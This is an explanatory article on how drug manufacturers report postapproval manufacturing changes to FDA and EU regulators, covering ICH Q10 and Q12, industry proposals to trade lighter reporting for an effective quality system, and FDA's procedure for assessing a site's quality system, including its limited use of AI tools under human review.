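# Reduced Change Reporting for Drug Manufacturers with Proven Quality Systems

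## How changes to approved medicines are reported

Reduced change reporting lets a drug manufacturer with a proven quality system change how it makes an approved medicine with less notice to the regulator, or with a shorter wait. It modifies older, more general rules. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, the approval covers the active ingredient, recipe, process, equipment, factory and tests. A company that later wants to change one of these generally has to tell FDA, and for the riskiest changes it has to wait for permission. European regulators work in much the same way.

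Companies make such changes all the time, because medicines stay on sale for decades while machines wear out and suppliers close. Most changes do no harm, but some alter the medicine unintentionally. Powder tumbles differently in a larger blender, which may spread the active ingredient unevenly, so that some tablets contain too much and others too little. An ingredient from a new supplier can meet the specification and still have coarser particles, which affect how quickly the tablet dissolves. Even a new test method matters, although it doesn't alter the tablets, because bad batches will pass if it misses an impurity that the old method caught.

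Patients cannot see or taste any of this, and tests on finished tablets can miss it. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* describes a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, since testing destroys the tablets. If one tablet in a thousand were defective, the batch would hold 2,000 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about nine times in ten. Regulators therefore rely heavily on control of the manufacturing process and want to be told when it changes.

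### The US reporting categories

FDA developed its present approach in the 1990s through a series of guidances on scale-up and postapproval changes (the SUPAC guidances). Congress wrote the approach into law in 1997, and FDA issued the detailed rule in 2004. According to FDA's *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026), the aim was to spare companies the approval process for changes that were unlikely to affect the product. This also let FDA reviewers concentrate on the changes that posed the greatest risk. The agency is now considering updating the guidances, most of which date from 1995 to 1997. RAPS's *Pharma groups say SUPAC guidelines should be updated, better aligned with ICH* reports that three industry groups want the update to fit modern manufacturing and the guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators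 and industry agree on common technical standards.

For drugs, the rule is section 314.70 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 314.70). The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, titles it *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, where NDA stands for new drug application. The company must notify FDA of every change to a condition established in the approved application, beyond the variations that the application already allows. The rule sorts changes into reporting categories by their potential to harm the drug's "identity, strength, quality, purity, or potency". The category determines how much FDA knows about a change when the changed product goes on sale. In every category, the company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it distributes any product made that way.

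A change with a substantial potential for harm needs a prior approval supplement (PAS). Examples are a new formulation, a different sterilization method, or a new way of synthesizing the active substance that may leave different impurities in it. The company describes the change, names the products and sites involved, and submits its studies and their data. It may not distribute the changed product until FDA approves the supplement, though it can ask for a faster review if delay would cause extraordinary hardship.

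If a change has a moderate potential for harm, the company files a "changes being effected in 30 days" supplement, or CBE-30. It contains the same information as a PAS, but the company may begin distributing the changed product 30 days after FDA receives the supplement, even if FDA has not finished its review. During those 30 days, FDA can stop the company if the change belongs in a PAS or if required information is missing. If FDA later disapproves the change, it may order the company to stop distribution, but some of the product may already be in pharmacies by then.

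For certain moderate changes, FDA does not require the 30-day wait. The company files a CBE-0 supplement and may distribute the product as soon as FDA receives it. These changes include adding a test or tightening a control to give more assurance of quality, and changing the container size or shape for some nonsterile products. The company has assessed the change by then, but FDA need not have started its review.

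Changes with minimal potential for harm go into the annual report. For example, a company that replaces a machine with one of the same design and operating principle can usually sell what the new machine makes before reporting the replacement. The law lets FDA set up categories of change that need no supplement (FDA, 2004). The annual report must still give the date and a full description of each change, the supporting data, and a statement that the company assessed the effects. For biologics (medicines such as vaccines and therapeutic proteins), the report covers the year before each anniversary of approval and is due within 60 days of that anniversary, so FDA may not learn of a change until about 14 months after it was made.

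Companies do not report changes in the category below the annual report. They evaluate and record these changes internally, and FDA may look at the records during an inspection. However, in *ICH Q12* (2021), a draft guidance on how the ICH guideline of that name applies in the United States, FDA asks companies to include a copy of any test procedure modified in this way in the annual report, for information only.

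When a regulation or guidance allows a less burdensome reporting category for a change, the company *must* use it. FDA guidance is normally a recommendation, but FDA notes that guidance adjusting reporting categories under the 1997 law creates enforceable duties. The agency can therefore move a whole class of changes to a lighter category without rewriting the regulation.

The same 1997 law covers generic drugs, whose abbreviated applications are called ANDAs (FDA, *Certain Postapproval Requirements and Resources for ANDAs*, 2026). Biologics have a parallel rule, 21 CFR 601.12 (eCFR, *Changes to an approved application*), which uses the same three grades of risk and also covers changes in responsible personnel.

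The European Union calls postapproval changes "variations" and sorts them into types. The table uses the common ICH terms to match these types to the US categories, following *FDA adopts ICH Q12*, a trade news item. The match is approximate because each region defines its own categories.

| US category | Rule for drugs (21 CFR) | Rule for biologics (21 CFR) | ICH term | EU type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
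| PAS | 314.70(b) | 601.12(b) | Prior approval | II |
| CBE-30 | 314.70(c) | 601.12(c) | Notification, moderate | IB |
| CBE-0 | 314.70(c)(6) | 601.12(c)(5) | Notification, low | IA |
| Annual report | 314.70(d) | 601.12(d) | Notification, low | IA |
| Not reported | None | None | Not reported | None |

A new EU regulation amending the rules became applicable on 1 January 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*. It introduced an annual update for Type IA variations, which Girard lists among the procedural changes. New guidelines on the types of variation followed on 15 January 2026. Whether the old or the new guidelines govern a Type IA variation depends on the day the company put the change into effect in its quality system. For Types IB and II, it depends on the day of submission, according to the *Guidance on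 the application of the revised variations framework* from HMA, the network of national medicines agencies. The distinction makes sense because companies report Type IA changes after making them.

### Established conditions and the blender example

An application for a new medicine runs to thousands of pages, and a company needs to know which parts are legally binding. ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), the guideline known as ICH Q12, defines "established conditions" as the legally binding information necessary to assure product quality. A company that changes an established condition must make a submission to the regulator. Everything else in the application is supportive information, which the company may change without a report.

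The product lifecycle management (PLCM) document lists each established condition and the reporting category for changing it. The US FDA recommends a table that also names the sites where the conditions apply. The company sends an updated version whenever it reports a change to an established condition.

FDA includes an example PLCM table for a tablet made in four steps: powder blending, roller compaction, tablet compression and film coating. In the first step, the active substance and three other ingredients are mixed at a scale of 200 kg in a V-blender, a V-shaped vessel that tumbles powder. The manufacturer would report an increase of up to ten times that scale in its annual report and anything larger as a CBE-0.

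Suppose the company wants to blend 600 kg at a time. It studies the effect of the larger scale, starts production, sells the tablets and lists the change in its next annual report. The same procedure applies up to 2,000 kg. At 2,400 kg the company must send FDA a supplement, but it may sell the tablets as soon as FDA receives it. The tenfold limit determines whether FDA learns of the change at once or possibly a year later.

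Some other changes in the table require stricter reporting. The blender works by diffusion mixing, and switching to another operating principle requires a PAS, as does changing the order of the four steps. Switching to a different type of blender that works on the same principle goes in the annual report. The table also permits 10 to 20 revolutions per minute for 15 to 25 minutes, and changing that range requires a CBE-30. An operator can move from 12 to 18 revolutions per minute without reporting it, because both speeds are within the range.

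The specimen puts a tenfold increase in scale in a lighter reporting category than a few extra revolutions per minute, but it doesn't give the scientific reasons. Each line only cites the page of the application where the company would justify it. The categories are therefore illustrative, and another company's blender could have different ones. The guidance is also still a draft. FDA issued it in May 2021, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among its 2026 entries up to late October.

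### Good manufacturing practice and the pharmaceutical quality system

Good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in the United States, where the C stands for "current") is the legal minimum standard for making medicines. It covers, among other things, suitable equipment, trained staff, reliable laboratories and the investigation of problems. US law considers a drug made in violation of it "adulterated", even if the drug itself has no defect, and FDA can ask a court to let it seize the drug. FDA says that many manufacturers exceed the minimum.

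A pharmaceutical quality system (PQS) is the management system a company uses to direct and control quality. ICH's *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2008), known as ICH Q10, describes a model PQS that includes the GMP rules and adds to them. The model covers a medicine from development to withdrawal from sale, whereas regional GMP rules do not explicitly address every stage. Because the additions are optional, a site can comply fully with GMP and still have a rather basic PQS. This raises the question of whether one compliant site deserves more trust than another.

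The ICH Q10 model has four elements. The first is a system for monitoring process performance and product quality, which uses production data, complaints and recalls to check that the process remains under control. The second is a system for corrective and preventive action, in which staff look for the root cause of a failure and act to stop it recurring, or act on a warning sign before anything fails. The third is change management. The fourth is management review, in which managers consider inspection findings, complaints and the results of earlier changes, and decide where to put people and money.

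Two "enablers" support these elements. Knowledge management means collecting and sharing what the company learns about its products and processes, so that an engineer planning to use a larger blender can find out what happened during the last scale-up. Quality risk management (QRM) means systematically assessing and controlling risks to product quality. A separate guideline, ICH Q9, sets out the principles and tools of QRM.

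Change management is the part of a quality system that matters most for reporting. Under ICH Q10, a company evaluates the risk of a proposed change, putting more effort into riskier changes. It compares the change with the marketing authorization to decide whether it has to file anything. Before making the change, the company sets the criteria for judging it, and experts from departments such as manufacturing, quality and regulatory affairs check that it is technically justified. Afterward, the company checks that the change achieved its purpose and did not harm the product. Changes too small to report go through the same evaluation.

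The company first decides which reporting category a change belongs in, and FDA relies more on the site's own change management when the category is lighter. If the company chooses a CBE-30 for a change that needed a PAS, FDA has 30 days to notice before sales begin. A change wrongly placed in the annual report may have been in use for months before a reviewer reads about it, and FDA may discover one wrongly left unreported only if an inspector checks the relevant file.

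### The default rule

Yet the ordinary categories depend on the risk of the change, not on how good that change management is. Two sites that install the same larger blender for the same product file the same report, even if one has an excellent record and the other has barely passed its inspections. Companies can get a lighter category by agreeing in advance with FDA on a protocol that fixes the tests a future change must pass. But the reason given in eCFR is that the protocol lowers the risk of that type of change, not that the company has a good general reputation.

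A few exceptions in the US rules make reporting requirements stricter. Under paragraph (g) of the eCFR text, FDA may require prior approval of every change proposed by a biologics company that repeatedly fails to comply with the reporting rule. For drugs, a PAS is necessary when FDA is reassessing the validity of an application because of serious doubts about the integrity of its data. A company can therefore lose access to the lighter reporting categories through bad conduct, but the ordinary rules don't ease reporting for companies with good records. In 2008, an annex to ICH Q10 raised the possibility of easier change procedures for companies that could demonstrate an effective PQS and a sound understanding of their products. ICH Q12 later made an effective PQS a condition for the full benefit of its tools.

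## The proposal to trade lighter reporting for an effective quality system

In 2008, ICH attached a one-page annex to its quality system guideline. It lists four things a company might demonstrate and what a regulator might offer in return for each. The table below paraphrases the annex from FDA's *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009), the US edition of ICH Q10.

| The company demonstrates | It may gain |
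| --- | --- |
| Compliance with GMP | Nothing extra ("status quo") |
| An effective PQS | Inspections that depend more on risk |
| Understanding of its product and process | Science-based assessment of quality, new ways of validating the process, real-time release |
| Both an effective PQS and that understanding | All of the above, and easier postapproval changes |

Under risk-based inspection, inspectors spend less time at sites where they expect fewer problems. Real-time release lets a company release a batch based on measurements made during production, without waiting for tests on the finished tablets. These are useful privileges, but a company that has them still reports its changes as before. Easier reporting appears only in the last row, and ICH worded it cautiously, as an opportunity to "optimize science- and risk-based postapproval change processes".

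ICH called everything in the table a potential opportunity and left the actual process to each region. It didn't define an effective PQS or specify which reporting category a site with one would move to, so regulators could agree with the guideline without changing anything. In the body of the guideline, ICH did state the general principle that a regulator's treatment of a site or product should depend on how well the company understands the product and process, on the results of its QRM and on how effective its PQS is.

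### Why one condition is not enough

Two invented companies show why easier reporting needs both conditions. The first spent ten years developing a tablet and knows it very well. Its scientists found that the powder mixes evenly in a large blender only if the vessel is less than 60% full, and the company has their report on file. One of its sites then installs a larger blender on a tight schedule, and nobody sends the plan to the scientists. The operators fill the vessel to 80% because the old instructions are still posted by the machine. The quality unit closes the change record before the results from the first batches come back.

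The other company runs a careful site, but it bought its tablet from a competitor, and most of the development reports went missing in the sale. When the supplier of one ingredient closes, experts from four departments review a replacement, set acceptance criteria in advance and test three batches, which all pass. However, the new ingredient has finer particles, which make the tablets dissolve more slowly after a year on the shelf. The site followed every step of its procedure, but nobody knew to test for this. ICH Q10 does tell companies to make sure that essential information moves with a product when its ownership changes.

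Reviewers read about the product in the application, while inspectors see how a site handles changes. ICH therefore later recommended that reviewers have access to inspection conclusions and that inspectors have the latest PLCM document.

### What ICH Q12 added

By 2014, ICH acknowledged that companies had not gained the "operational flexibility" it had hoped for, according to a summary titled *Final Concept Paper ICH Q12*. At a European workshop, Robert and Cook (2015) presented ICH's reasons for this. Regulators' procedures were complex and did not always reflect risk, companies had little incentive to improve their processes, and both sides were spending resources on unimportant matters. Industry was partly to blame because it had not planned ahead.

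ICH Q12, adopted in November 2019, supplied the practical tools, such as established conditions and the PLCM document. Under ICH Q12, the better a company understands its product, the fewer established conditions it has to list. A company that knows little about how its process affects the tablet has to list many machine settings and material properties. A company that has studied how they interact can list only the most important ones. If it also measures the product continuously and adjusts the process automatically, it may be able to commit mainly to results, such as the evenness of the blend, and leave many of the settings off the list.

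ICH made an effective PQS "necessary across the entire supply chain and product lifecycle" for using these tools. This requirement covers both the company holding the approval and any contractor that makes the tablets for it. Under the guideline, though, the reporting category for a change depends mainly on the change's risk and on what the company knows about it. A site with an excellent PQS has no clear claim to a lighter category than a site whose PQS is merely effective.

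ICH wrote that it had no intention "to require a specific inspection assessing the state of the PQS" before a company could use the guideline. Ordinary inspections continue, and a company can lose the benefits if it does badly in them. ICH noted that a site can comply with GMP in general while it is still correcting deficiencies too minor for regulatory action. If those deficiencies weaken its change management, the inspection outcome "may result in restrictions on the ability to utilise flexibility". A site could therefore lose lighter reporting over problems that would not otherwise lead to regulatory action.

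ICH also expects companies to tell the affected regulators about a critical failure in a PQS anywhere in the supply chain, and it encourages regulators to share this information with each other. It did not define "critical", so the company has to decide which failures are critical.

Products approved before ICH Q12 usually have no list of established conditions. The guideline offers a set procedure for making some frequent changes to these products, such as changes to test methods. A company with effective change management follows the steps, makes the change and then notifies the regulator, although some regions may still require prior approval. Older products are harder to fit into the rest of the scheme. In comments in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH guideline Q12* (2019), the advisory firm Kinapse warned that companies might need extra development studies before they could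 propose established conditions for these products.

Regional law also limits the benefits. In the European Union, any flexibility has to come from specific provisions of the variations rules, and EMA noted that this affects how fully the flexibility of ICH Q12 can apply there. During the consultation, European trade associations had doubted that applying only parts of the guideline would reduce anyone's workload, and they feared that the same product could have different established conditions and reporting categories in different countries.

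### The One Voice of Quality proposals

Large drug companies wanted regulators to go further. Vinther and Ramnarine (2019) set out the idea in *Solving the Global Continual Improvement and Innovation Challenge* on behalf of quality chiefs at more than 25 companies, who called their campaign One Voice of Quality. Ramnarine, Vinther and colleagues (2020) made the detailed proposal in *Industry One-Voice-of-Quality (1VQ) Solutions*. Its sponsors included the heads of quality at Pfizer, Novartis, Roche, Sanofi and the generics company Teva.

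They complained that the relief offered in 2008 had never arrived. Twelve years later, they wrote, regulators had still issued no guidance on how to measure a PQS's effectiveness or how a company could demonstrate it. Reviewers did not consider the PQS when assessing a particular change, and inspectors did not examine how well it handled such changes.

This is the industry's own account, but some regulators had conceded much of it. According to Pink Sheet's *How Inspectorates Will Judge Quality Systems' Ability To Manage Manufacturing Changes*, FDA set out a vision in 2002 of an industry that reliably makes good medicines "without extensive regulatory oversight". PIC/S, an association of national inspectorates, wrote in a 2019 note that this vision had "probably not been realized to a meaningful extent". One reason was that inspectors might need help judging a PQS, and PIC/S has since published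 a checklist for them.

The quality chiefs' flowchart shows how their proposal would work. When a site proposes a change, the company first asks whether the change could affect the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, and whether it has any legal or regulatory consequences. If the answer to both is no, the company records its reasons, makes the change and reports nothing. Otherwise it carries out a fuller risk assessment. Much as under the existing categories, it then seeks prior approval for a high-risk change and only notifies the regulator of any other.

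The new element is that the same change could fall into different categories at different companies, depending on what each company knows, how it controls the risks and how effective its PQS is. Ramnarine and colleagues accepted that many countries would have to alter their rules to allow this.

In return, the companies treated GMP as a prerequisite and offered to meet a higher standard. They would monitor their processes in near real time and use control charts to catch drift before a batch failed. Qualified experts would evaluate each change, and independent colleagues could review the evaluation. No change should increase the risk. After a major change, the site would take more samples of the product and alert the staff who track side effects. Senior managers would review how many changes missed their aims or had unintended consequences.

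One suggested indicator is the percentage of changes that the PQS handles without prior approval. This is a natural measure of efficiency, but managers who want to raise the percentage have a reason to classify changes as low-risk.

The campaign then published worked examples. Ramnarine, Rolke and O'Donnell (2020), in *Effective Management of Post-Approval Changes in the Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS)*, dealt with laboratory instruments. Some applications name the exact model of an instrument, so replacing a discontinued one can require approval in some countries. They argued that if the test method stays the same and the company shows that the new instrument gives equivalent results, the company should make the change at once and correct the application the next time it files something else. BioPharm International's *Industry 1VQ Solutions* (2022) covers a similarly modest change, moving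 tests to another laboratory at the same site that regulators have already approved for other tests. PharmTech's *Industry 1VQ Solutions* covers changes that only tighten the registered conditions. The company would report these changes after making them.

These are all hard to object to. PharmTech's *Industry 1VQ Solutions* (2022) gives a bolder example, in which a company that receives a liquid active substance would stop running an identity test on it and rely on visual verification instead. The campaign considers this change low-risk if the company can answer a list of questions favorably, and a notification would then replace prior approval. Many clear liquids look alike, so whether the change is low-risk depends heavily on those questions and on who answers them.

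By 2024 the campaign's tone was more impatient. In *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System*, Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues (2024) wrote that the conditions attached to flexibility had mainly produced more paperwork. For low-risk changes they preferred an arrangement they called "do and tell", in which the company makes the change first and the regulator could still learn of it from a CBE supplement or the annual report.

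### Reasons to trust the company

The company usually knows more about a change than the person who reviews it. Its staff can draw on years of batch records and complaints, and its engineers have run the equipment being replaced, while the reviewer works from a submission. Vinther and colleagues cite an informal survey of major vaccine makers in which regulators approved more than 99% of the changes submitted for prior approval, so companies appear to spend a lot of time waiting for reviews that rarely end in refusal.

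The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies knew that a reviewer would read those submissions, and nobody counted the poor changes they dropped or fixed for that reason. Reviewers also know some things that a company doesn't, because they see the same kind of change go wrong at competitors whose files are confidential.

The better argument is that regulators have limited time. For the 18 large companies in the 2024 study, national regulators approved about 2,700 submissions per company each year, counting each country's approval separately. Time spent reviewing a replacement laboratory instrument can't be spent reviewing a new sterilization method. If inspectors have already established that a site manages small changes well, reviewing each one adds little protection.

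Waiting for approval also does harm, because old equipment stays in use and sometimes a site needs a change to satisfy GMP inspectors in one country but can't make it until another country approves. Of the 146,550 prior approvals that the 18 companies received from 2019 to 2021, 28% took more than six months. Only one of 156 countries approved everything within that time. Supply also becomes fragile when each country has approved a different set of changes. One author recalled a vaccine for which the company made 83 batches in a year to 55 different versions of the registered details for this reason.

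But these numbers are at least as good an argument for having countries accept each other's reviews, which the authors also recommend. The main problem, as they stress, is that dozens of countries review the same change separately and the slowest take years. Even if FDA let an excellent site make any change it liked, the site would still have to produce the old version for the slow countries. Mutual acceptance would address this more directly than rewarding a good PQS. The study anonymized the countries, so readers can't tell how much of the delay came from the United States or Europe.

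The proposal also cites an FDA finding that manufacturing quality problems caused 62% of US drug shortages between 2013 and 2017 as a reason to let companies improve their processes faster. A skeptic could equally use the finding to question how many quality systems deserve the extra trust.

### Objections to the trade

A company that judges its own changes has an incentive to choose a lighter reporting category, which saves it time and money. In the One Voice of Quality flowchart, a company that answers no to the opening questions skips both the detailed risk assessment and the reporting, so it misses the checks most likely to catch a wrong answer.

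Supporters can reply that GMP rules already require an independent quality unit, and that inspectors can read the recorded reasons later. ICH Q12 adds a stronger safeguard by having regulators approve the company's proposed established conditions and their reporting categories before any change takes place. In FDA's blender example, a company that increases the scale eightfold doesn't have to decide whether that is risky, because FDA would already have accepted a tenfold limit. The objection has more force against the One Voice of Quality approach, which leaves more of these decisions until the change comes up, when the company may be in a hurry.

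Even an honest company with a good PQS will sometimes put a change in the wrong category. If a site makes 300 small changes a year and categorizes 99% of them correctly, it still gets three wrong. Its record also consists mostly of routine replacements, which are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar change. And changes that are harmless individually can add up. For example, a larger blender, a finer ingredient and a faster tablet press might each be acceptable alone but together make the tablets dissolve too slowly. Ramnarine and colleagues told managers to watch for such cumulative effects, but didn't explain how an outsider would know whether the managers had done so.

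Prior approval doesn't prevent every mistake either, and the proposals keep it for the changes that could do the most damage. The site also has to check each change afterward, which is more reassuring when mistakes show up quickly. A faulty laboratory instrument will give different results from the old one within days, if the site runs them side by side. Tablets that lose strength in their second year on the shelf may reach many patients before anyone notices. Comparing how often changes cause defects with and without prior approval would help, but neither the 2020 paper nor the 2024 one does so.

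Established companies would gain the most. The campaign's sponsors are mainly large companies that have been inspected for decades and can afford the statisticians and monitoring systems that the proposed standard requires. A new company with one product has made too few changes to show that it manages them well, so it would wait longer than its established competitors for permission to improve its process.

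There are partial answers to this. ICH Q10 lets a company take its size and complexity into account when designing its PQS, and because ICH Q12 requires no special inspection beforehand, a newcomer doesn't need a long record to use its tools. A small company can also hire a contract manufacturer with a good record, and one of these, Catalent, is among the campaign's sponsors. But if regulators make it easier for newcomers to qualify, they rely more on untested quality systems. Vinther and colleagues suggest that PIC/S could issue a statement to sites that meet its standard for managing changes, which companies could then use to request lighter reporting. A new site could earn this statement as well as an old one, provided that inspectors can distinguish a PQS that works from one that is only well documented.

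## How FDA decides whether a site's quality system is good enough

FDA judges a site's PQS when a company asks for lighter reporting in a particular application, and it relies mostly on records it already holds. It does not certify sites as having a good PQS. Since November 2024, its reviewers have followed *Implementation of Established Conditions as Described in ICH Q12* (2024), procedure 5018.3 in the agency's Manual of Policies and Procedures (MAPP). Taking part is voluntary. If a company proposes no established conditions of its own, it stays under the ordinary rules and FDA does not assess its sites for this purpose.

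### What companies can ask for

*Advancing Pharmaceutical Quality System (PQS) Assessment to Support ICH Q12 Implementation* (Ward, 2026), a presentation from FDA's Office of Quality Surveillance, gives four illustrative examples of lighter reporting categories that a company might request.

| Change | Usual category | Requested category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger batches of the finished drug | PAS | CBE-30 |
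| New filling line for filling and closing vials | PAS | CBE-30 |
| New limits for in-process controls on critical parameters | CBE-30 | Annual report |
| New upper limit on the filling weight of vials, bottles or prefilled syringes | CBE-30 | Annual report |

Companies still report all four changes to FDA, although FDA may not learn of the new limits until months after the changed product goes on sale. The new limits must stay within a range the company has already validated, which makes the delay easier to accept. The filling line is probably the boldest request, because vials usually hold injectable medicines and a badly installed line could contaminate them.

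### From proposal to decision

Suppose a company makes an injectable medicine at its own site and at a contractor's, and wants to increase its batch size at both under a CBE-30. It can ask for this in the original application or later, in a PAS. The cover letter must say that the company is proposing established conditions, and the PLCM document must give the FDA number of every site that will use them. Some companies write only "notification" as the category, and reviewers then ask which of the US notification categories they mean.

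A project manager adds an assessor from the Office of Quality Surveillance to the usual review team. Members of two internal groups also join, partly to keep decisions consistent across applications.

The company has to explain to reviewers why it listed certain settings as established conditions and left out others that FDA would normally expect. It can support its explanation with development studies, experience with similar products, scientific principles or years of commercial production. FDA warns reviewers not to accept that a setting matters little just because the company controls it tightly. Tight temperature control, for instance, makes overheating less likely but doesn't reduce the damage overheating would do to the medicine. Reviewers also consider whether one change would require others. A larger batch might need a longer mixing time, and the proposed reporting category has to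 account for the combined risk.

If a company proposes a reporting category that the regulations already provide for, reviewers don't need to examine its reasons any further. But if a proposal would give a site more flexibility than the regulations and guidance normally allow, reviewers must tell the Office of Quality Surveillance by the middle of the review. That office then assesses the PQS of each site that would get the extra flexibility. In the example, it would assess both the company's own site and the contractor's.

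FDA also checks compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP). Assessors warn the team if a site doesn't comply now or if its history looks bad. One warning sign is that FDA classified the site as "official action indicated" (OAI), its most serious inspection result, and then moved it to the milder "voluntary action indicated" within the last five years. Another is that FDA staff recommended OAI but the agency chose the milder result.

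The PQS assessor looks for signs that the site would misuse or mishandle the extra freedom. In FDA's examples, a lack of data integrity (unreliable records) casts doubt on the established conditions, presumably because the company used such records to choose them. If a site has made changes outside its change management or doesn't follow its own procedures, that casts doubt on the reporting categories. It would be rash to let such a site decide alone that a larger batch is ready for sale.

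The team then considers its scientific judgment together with the PQS assessment, and a company needs to do well on both. If the science is sound but the PQS raises concerns, FDA asks the company to return to the normal reporting category. FDA asks for more evidence or a stricter proposal when the PQS is excellent but the scientific support is weak. Fixing the PQS after an inspection doesn't make reviewers more lenient about the science unless the underlying data have also changed, for example because the site has disclosed previously unmentioned batches.

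Reviewers can't recommend approval of an application until they accept every established condition and reporting category in it. A company that refuses to compromise may therefore receive a complete response letter, in which FDA lists the problems that prevent approval. A dispute about how to report future changes could thus delay a new medicine, but companies seem to give way. FDA reported that it had not refused any application for this reason from its 2019 pilot to September 2023. Most applicants answered its questions or revised their proposals, and some withdrew their established conditions.

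### The evidence about a site

Ward lists the records that an assessor may use. Many come from inspections, including the inspector's full report, the Form 483 on which inspectors list their objections, and the site's reply. Assessors may also consult the site's quality manual and its product quality reviews, which periodically summarize how each product has performed.

Other records concern medicines that have already left the factory. Companies send FDA field alert reports about possible defects in distributed drugs, and biological product deviation reports for biologics. Patients and doctors complain through MedWatch, FDA's public reporting system. FDA also uses findings from foreign regulators with which it has mutual recognition agreements, its own warning letters and import alerts, and tips from informants. If information is missing, FDA can ask the company for it during the review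 or request records from the site under section 704(a)(4) of the drug law.

In the qualitative part of the assessment, assessors go through the ICH Q10 model point by point. *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Pharmaceutical Quality System* (Viehmann, 2022) gives examples of what they write. In one, a site's quality unit had neither thoroughly investigated a series of complaints about an autoinjector nor corrected the problem in time. The assessor found no evidence that anyone had checked whether the later corrections worked. Another entry was favorable because managers had used internal audits, complaints and investigations to make improvements. Under "quality policy", an assessor wrote only that the available documents contained no information.

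Field alerts show how a site behaves when something goes wrong. According to Viehmann's later presentation, *Pharmaceutical Quality System Effectiveness*, assessors ask whether staff reported the problem to managers quickly enough to meet FDA's deadline, whether the investigation followed a structured method, and whether the site planned to check its correction afterward. Several alerts about the same kind of failure suggest that the site never found the real cause.

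The quantitative part uses field alerts too. In 2022 Viehmann presented five measures, which the table paraphrases.

| Measure | What FDA calculates |
| --- | --- |
| Investigation time | Median number of days the site takes to close a field alert |
| Root cause found | Share of alerts for which the site identified a root cause |
| Repeat deviations | Share of alerts with the same root cause and dosage form |
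| Corrective action | Share of alerts that led only to retraining or a revised procedure |
| Human error | Share of root causes that involved human error |

High shares in the last three rows are a bad sign. A site that keeps blaming its operators for mistakes and retraining them has probably not investigated why the mistakes were so easy to make. FDA's machine-learning models predict a site's results for the coming year from past alerts, recent inspections and other information about the site. Staff can compare these predictions with those for similar sites.

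These measures have weaknesses. A site that files two alerts in a year and attributes one to human error scores 50%, but two alerts are too few for the score to mean much. The site also decides what the root cause was, so it could improve its score by describing the same mistake differently. Biologics makers report defects through deviation reports instead of field alerts, so there is less direct evidence for the models to use when a site makes only biologics, and most of the requests so far have been for biologics.

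The assessor weighs the qualitative and quantitative parts together and describes the site's strengths, weaknesses and gaps in the evidence. Ward gives no formula, weights or pass mark. The presentation describes an effective PQS as one that delivers products of suitable quality, keeps processes under control, finds improvements and uses knowledge and QRM to make better decisions. Reasonable assessors could disagree about whether a mediocre site meets that description.

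### AI tools in the assessment

FDA uses AI at three points in this work. One tool helps staff decide which supplements to evaluate first. During an assessment, staff use prepared prompts to have an AI system extract and summarize information from the site's records, with references. After approval, a monitoring tool analyzes inspection results, defect reports and trends at the site. Ward states that "human assessors retain final judgment".

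The references should help assessors catch errors in a summary by letting them check it against the inspection report. They are less useful for finding what the AI system left out, because omitted information has no reference. Ward does not report how often the tools make errors or how often assessors disagree with them.

### Gaps in the evidence

ICH Q10 isn't a legal requirement, and ordinary inspections mainly cover GMP, so FDA's files can contain little about the subjects that a PQS assessment covers. Viehmann acknowledged in 2022 that inspections and defect reports did not routinely capture every element of ICH Q10. FDA added more ICH Q10 material to its inspection program in October 2022, but Viehmann still listed the gap afterward.

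FDA tells its staff that uncertainty about a site's pharmaceutical quality system should not, on its own, prevent a company from getting flexibility that the science supports. Staff also cannot request an inspection before approval just to resolve that uncertainty. If an inspection is going ahead for other reasons, they tell the inspectors about the company's proposal, who can then look at how the site manages changes and whether its development studies are reliable. Staff can also recommend an inspection after approval to follow up on remaining concerns.

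This rule is practical because, without it, a well-run site could fail because no inspector had visited recently or recorded the right information. But a site with a sparse file may pass more easily than one whose faults FDA has documented, so the assessment is better at catching sites with known problems than at showing that the others are good.

### Why a new site doesn't inherit the relief

Companies often add a manufacturing site after a drug is approved, to make more of it or to have a backup. In its 2021 draft guidance, FDA warns them not to assume that the established conditions approved for the first site will apply at the new one. In the supplement that adds the site, the company should reassess the relevant conditions and justify any differences.

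FDA also considers whether the new site should get the same flexibility as the old one. It looks at whether both sites operate under the same PQS, how well the new site has complied with the rules of FDA and other national regulators, and whether its practices follow ICH Q10, especially in change management. A sister site with the same procedures and managers will therefore qualify more easily than an unfamiliar contractor, but not automatically.

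Only part of the evidence that justified reduced reporting at one site applies at another. Suppose the first site has shown that its powder mixes evenly in batches of up to 2,000 kg. The company can send those reports to the new site, and the powder will behave in much the same way if the equipment is similar. But the engineers who noticed problems in earlier scale-ups may stay at the first site, and FDA can learn little about the people at the second from the first site's record of careful changes.

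If the PLCM document links certain conditions to one site only, the other site follows the ordinary regulations and guidance, so one application can have two sets of rules. For example, the old site might make a change under a CBE-30 while the new site needs a PAS for the same change. A company that wants identical batches from both sites may then have to wait for approval of the PAS, which removes much of the benefit of reduced reporting.

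The guidance containing these rules is still a draft. FDA completed related documents in 2026, including questions and answers on ICH Q10 in May and on manufacturing changes to biosimilars in October. FDA already accepts proposals and its staff have their own procedure, so companies don't have to wait for the final text. Under that procedure, if assessors have concerns about the pharmaceutical quality system at a new site, the team considers whether the site should have the lighter reporting categories.

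### What a 95% pass rate shows

In June 2026 Ward reported that FDA had completed 111 PQS assessments for 12 original applications and 33 supplements. Of these 45 submissions, 28 were for biologics, 17 were for new drugs, and none were for generics. FDA judged 95% of the sites to have an effective PQS.

Use of the scheme has grown slowly, although it is open to nearly every approved medicine. By September 2023 FDA had received 25 applications and supplements with established conditions, including those in its pilot. Eighteen were for biologics and seven for new drugs, and FDA had approved 14. A later count suggests an increase of about 20 in under three years, though it may not be fully comparable because it covers requests that led to PQS assessments.

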